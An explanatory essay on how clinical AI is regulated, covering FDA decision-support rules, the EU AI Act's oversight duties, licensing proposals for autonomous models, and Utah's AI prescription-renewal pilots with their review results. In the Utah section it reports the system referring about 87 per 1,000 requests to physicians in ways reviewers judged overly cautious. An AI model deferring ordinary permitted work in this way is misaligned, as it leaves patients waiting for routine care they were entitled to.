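American law leaves some decision-support software unregulated because a clinician is supposed to be judging its advice. In 2016, Congress excluded certain software from the definition of a medical device, which put it outside the control of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA explains how it applies the exclusion in its January guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To qualify, the software has to support a health professional, not a patient. It must also be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations,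 in the words of the statute, which the health law firm Hooper Lundy reproduces. The professional should not have to rely primarily on those recommendations to diagnose or treat an individual patient.

The exclusion may not cover urgent decisions. In its January guidance, the FDA says a professional may be unable to review advice independently if the decision is time-critical. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical". A sepsis protocol with a three-hour limit seems to qualify, but a developer could argue that three hours is plenty of time to read a recommendation.

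A bigger weakness is that this test covers only whether the professional can review the advice, and clinicians who can do so often miss its errors. Reviewing the basis for a recommendation also doesn't reveal a fact that nobody recorded, such as that the patient's dialysis session ended early on Tuesday.

The European Union's AI Act deals with the reviewer more directly. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing a system can do so effectively, which includes understanding its limits, remaining aware of automation bias, and being able to disregard, override or stop it. A hospital that uses such a system must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act generally treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before sale.

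These duties won't apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028, the new start date for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Even once the duties apply, the Act won't require the person overseeing the system to have met the patient.

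### Licensing the model

Another option is to hold the model itself to the standards of a clinician. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026), in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, propose licences for systems that make care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. The third author is the same Ezekiel Emanuel. Alon Bergman explains the steps in Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade*, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors:

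1. The model takes all three parts of the American medical licensing exam and any relevant specialty exams. It has to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate.
2. It then works in the clinic under supervision, as a doctor in residency does, while clinicians review its cases.
3. If it does well enough, it gets a licence for a defined set of tasks in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps, for example, but not prescribe without a clinician.
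4. The licence lasts one or two years, with continuous monitoring, and the model hands over anything serious or outside its permitted tasks to a human.

A new federal office, funded by developers' fees, would run the scheme. The clinic or hospital's duties would include testing the model on its own patients and reporting harm. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, an earlier warning system, to show that a vendor's good results don't guarantee good performance in a particular hospital.

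The exam is the weakest part of this proposal, since models' exam scores have risen without matching gains on realistic clinical tasks. The supervised period should reveal more if the supervisors see the patients. In Kano, physicians who read only the notes rated the model's help more favourably than those who had examined the same patients.

The threat of losing a licence also deters doctors, but it can't deter a model, so the penalty would have to work through the developer and the clinic. Suspending a model's licence could be more effective than disciplining a doctor in one respect, because it would stop the model from repeating its mistake with any other patient in that setting. The scheme would also need a liability rule, because licensing only determines who may treat patients and doesn't determine who compensates them.

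Some legislative proposals would go further or faster. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) discuss a bill in Congress that would let AI prescribe drugs without human sign-off, though they think independent practice may still be a stretch. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill for American states, would recognise autonomous AI as a new class of healthcare provider. Cicero Institute's similar *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would license systems in tiers, based on their role and the danger of the condition, and includes a finding that states must not use regulation to protect the incomes of human clinicians. Bergman would prefer states to leave testing of clinical competence to the federal government and concentrate on matters such as supervision and enforcement.

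### The FDA considers testing models like clinicians

The FDA raised a related idea on 18 August 2026 in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper isn't guidance, and the agency left open whether it would need new legal powers. Generative AI, which includes language models, is hard to test in the way ordinary software is tested because users can type anything and may get different answers to similar questions.

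*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) sorts risk along two axes. The first has four levels for what the device does: it gives information without directing action, directs action, acts under a professional's supervision, or acts fully autonomously. The second is how much harm could follow from relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. A note that dialysis patients can retain fluid would be at the lowest level on the first axis, a recommendation to give 1,000 ml would be one level up, and an order sent straight to the pump would be at the top. The possible harm to the dialysis patient is severe in all three cases.

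Lenz says a wrong output is more likely to cause harm when there is less oversight. That is reasonable if the supervisor catches errors, but a hurried supervisor who can't see the patient may barely reduce the risk or may add to it. The second axis is easier to defend, because a wrong dose of fluid is dangerous whoever approved it.

The FDA would assess competence in two stages. Developers would first put the device through standard tests of knowledge, safety and communication. They would then confirm that it works in clinical conditions, for instance by running it silently alongside real care, having it talk to actors playing patients, or conducting a trial. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz doubts it would, because in her firm's experience it has been reluctant to do this for other devices,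 despite guidance that allows it. She also thinks the two stages are essentially checks that device makers already do under other names.

Commentators disagree about how big a change this would be. Lenz says the proposals for testing before approval appear to fit within existing processes, while Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* predicts dramatic changes and, almost certainly, new legislation.

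Another question in the paper is whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes a recommendation to a patient any less directive. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* notes the agency's concern that some patients can't recognise a wrong answer and may act on it. This disclaimer shifts responsibility to a doctor who may not know that the conversation took place.

The paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and model developers, supported the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). But it asked the FDA to refine them and to leave out software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. If the FDA agreed, the exclusion for decision support would keep many tools for clinicians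 outside the new scheme.

The discussion paper doesn't settle who should answer for a mistake. RAPS reports that members of an earlier FDA advisory panel on generative AI disagreed about this. Some thought accountability might lie with manufacturers or with the health systems that use the devices, and some questioned whether the FDA should be involved, since it doesn't regulate the practice of medicine. One member, Peter Elkin, thought local governance probably mattered more than national governance because values are often local. His point applies to the dialysis patient's choice between risks, but local governance would leave a small clinic to assess a model that a federal agency finds difficult to test.

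### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot without waiting for federal rules. In the pilot, a system from Doctronic, the company whose chatbot refers some patients to physicians, renews prescriptions. State and federal laws don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

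The system can only renew prescriptions that a licensed professional has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. It covers about 190 common drugs, including birth control and drugs for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It can't start a drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, and Doctronic left out all injections as a precaution. Patients must be told that they are dealing with AI, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to a Doctronic physician.

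In Utah's pilot of Doctronic's AI prescription renewal system, a physician reviews the first 250 patients' renewals before they reach the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review the decisions afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead reports that 10% of cases are checked in the second phase. Throughout the pilot, the system is supposed to send complicated cases, such as patients who need new laboratory tests, to a physician.

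In May, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months, when physicians were still reviewing everything. The table converts the percentages in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* into numbers per 1,000 requests.

| What the system did | What the reviewing physician thought | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 655 |
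| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Referred the patient to a physician | Referral was appropriate | 193 |
| Referred the patient to a physician | Referral was overly cautious | 87 |

A second physician reviewed the renewals on which the first had wanted more information. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raises agreement from 91% to 97%. Even this generous count leaves about 22 renewals per 1,000 requests that neither physician approved.

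These results are encouraging for a simple task, but the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since started an independent review. Doctronic's physicians also judged each renewal from information the system had gathered. If a patient taking blood pressure tablets had begun to faint and the system hadn't asked about it, the system would have approved the renewal and the physician would have seen nothing wrong. The published results don't show how patients did afterwards, or how often ordinary clinics renew a prescription when they shouldn't.

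In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only after the launch. The board argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because someone has to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions. The state kept the pilot and set up a working group with the board. It also dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

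Someone also has to decide how cautious the system should be. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to overly cautious referrals. Utah's AI office welcomes the caution and says it isn't in a hurry to reduce it. A less cautious setting would save some patients a wait and expose others to a renewal they shouldn't get. Choosing the setting means deciding which risks patients should bear, once for everyone instead of case by case. A person still has to answer for that decision, even if no clinician reviews individual renewals.

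Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, credits Utah's pilot with Doctronic with meaningful safeguards but finds the contract unclear on the company's accountability if a prescribing error injures someone, TechTarget reports. She also warns that a vendor may change a system significantly after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic's founders already hope to move on to new prescriptions in low-risk situations, such as antibiotics, according to Fortune (2026).

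On 5 October, the state announced three more pilots. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes one company that will refill prescriptions and another that will draft exercise plans for pelvic floor problems. The third, Nolla Health, has a system that examines a scan of the patient's face and chooses among eight acne creams and gels. Utah consulted the licensing board this time, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. The drugs are mild, so company liability and occasional checks may be enough to protect patients.

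Each of Nolla's prescriptions carries a clinician's name, although no clinician writes it. A physician checks the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, and reviews those for the next 400 weekly, after they go out. From then on, the physician has to check only 10% of prescriptions, once a month, so up to 90% of these later prescriptions could go out under a clinician's name without a clinician ever seeing them.
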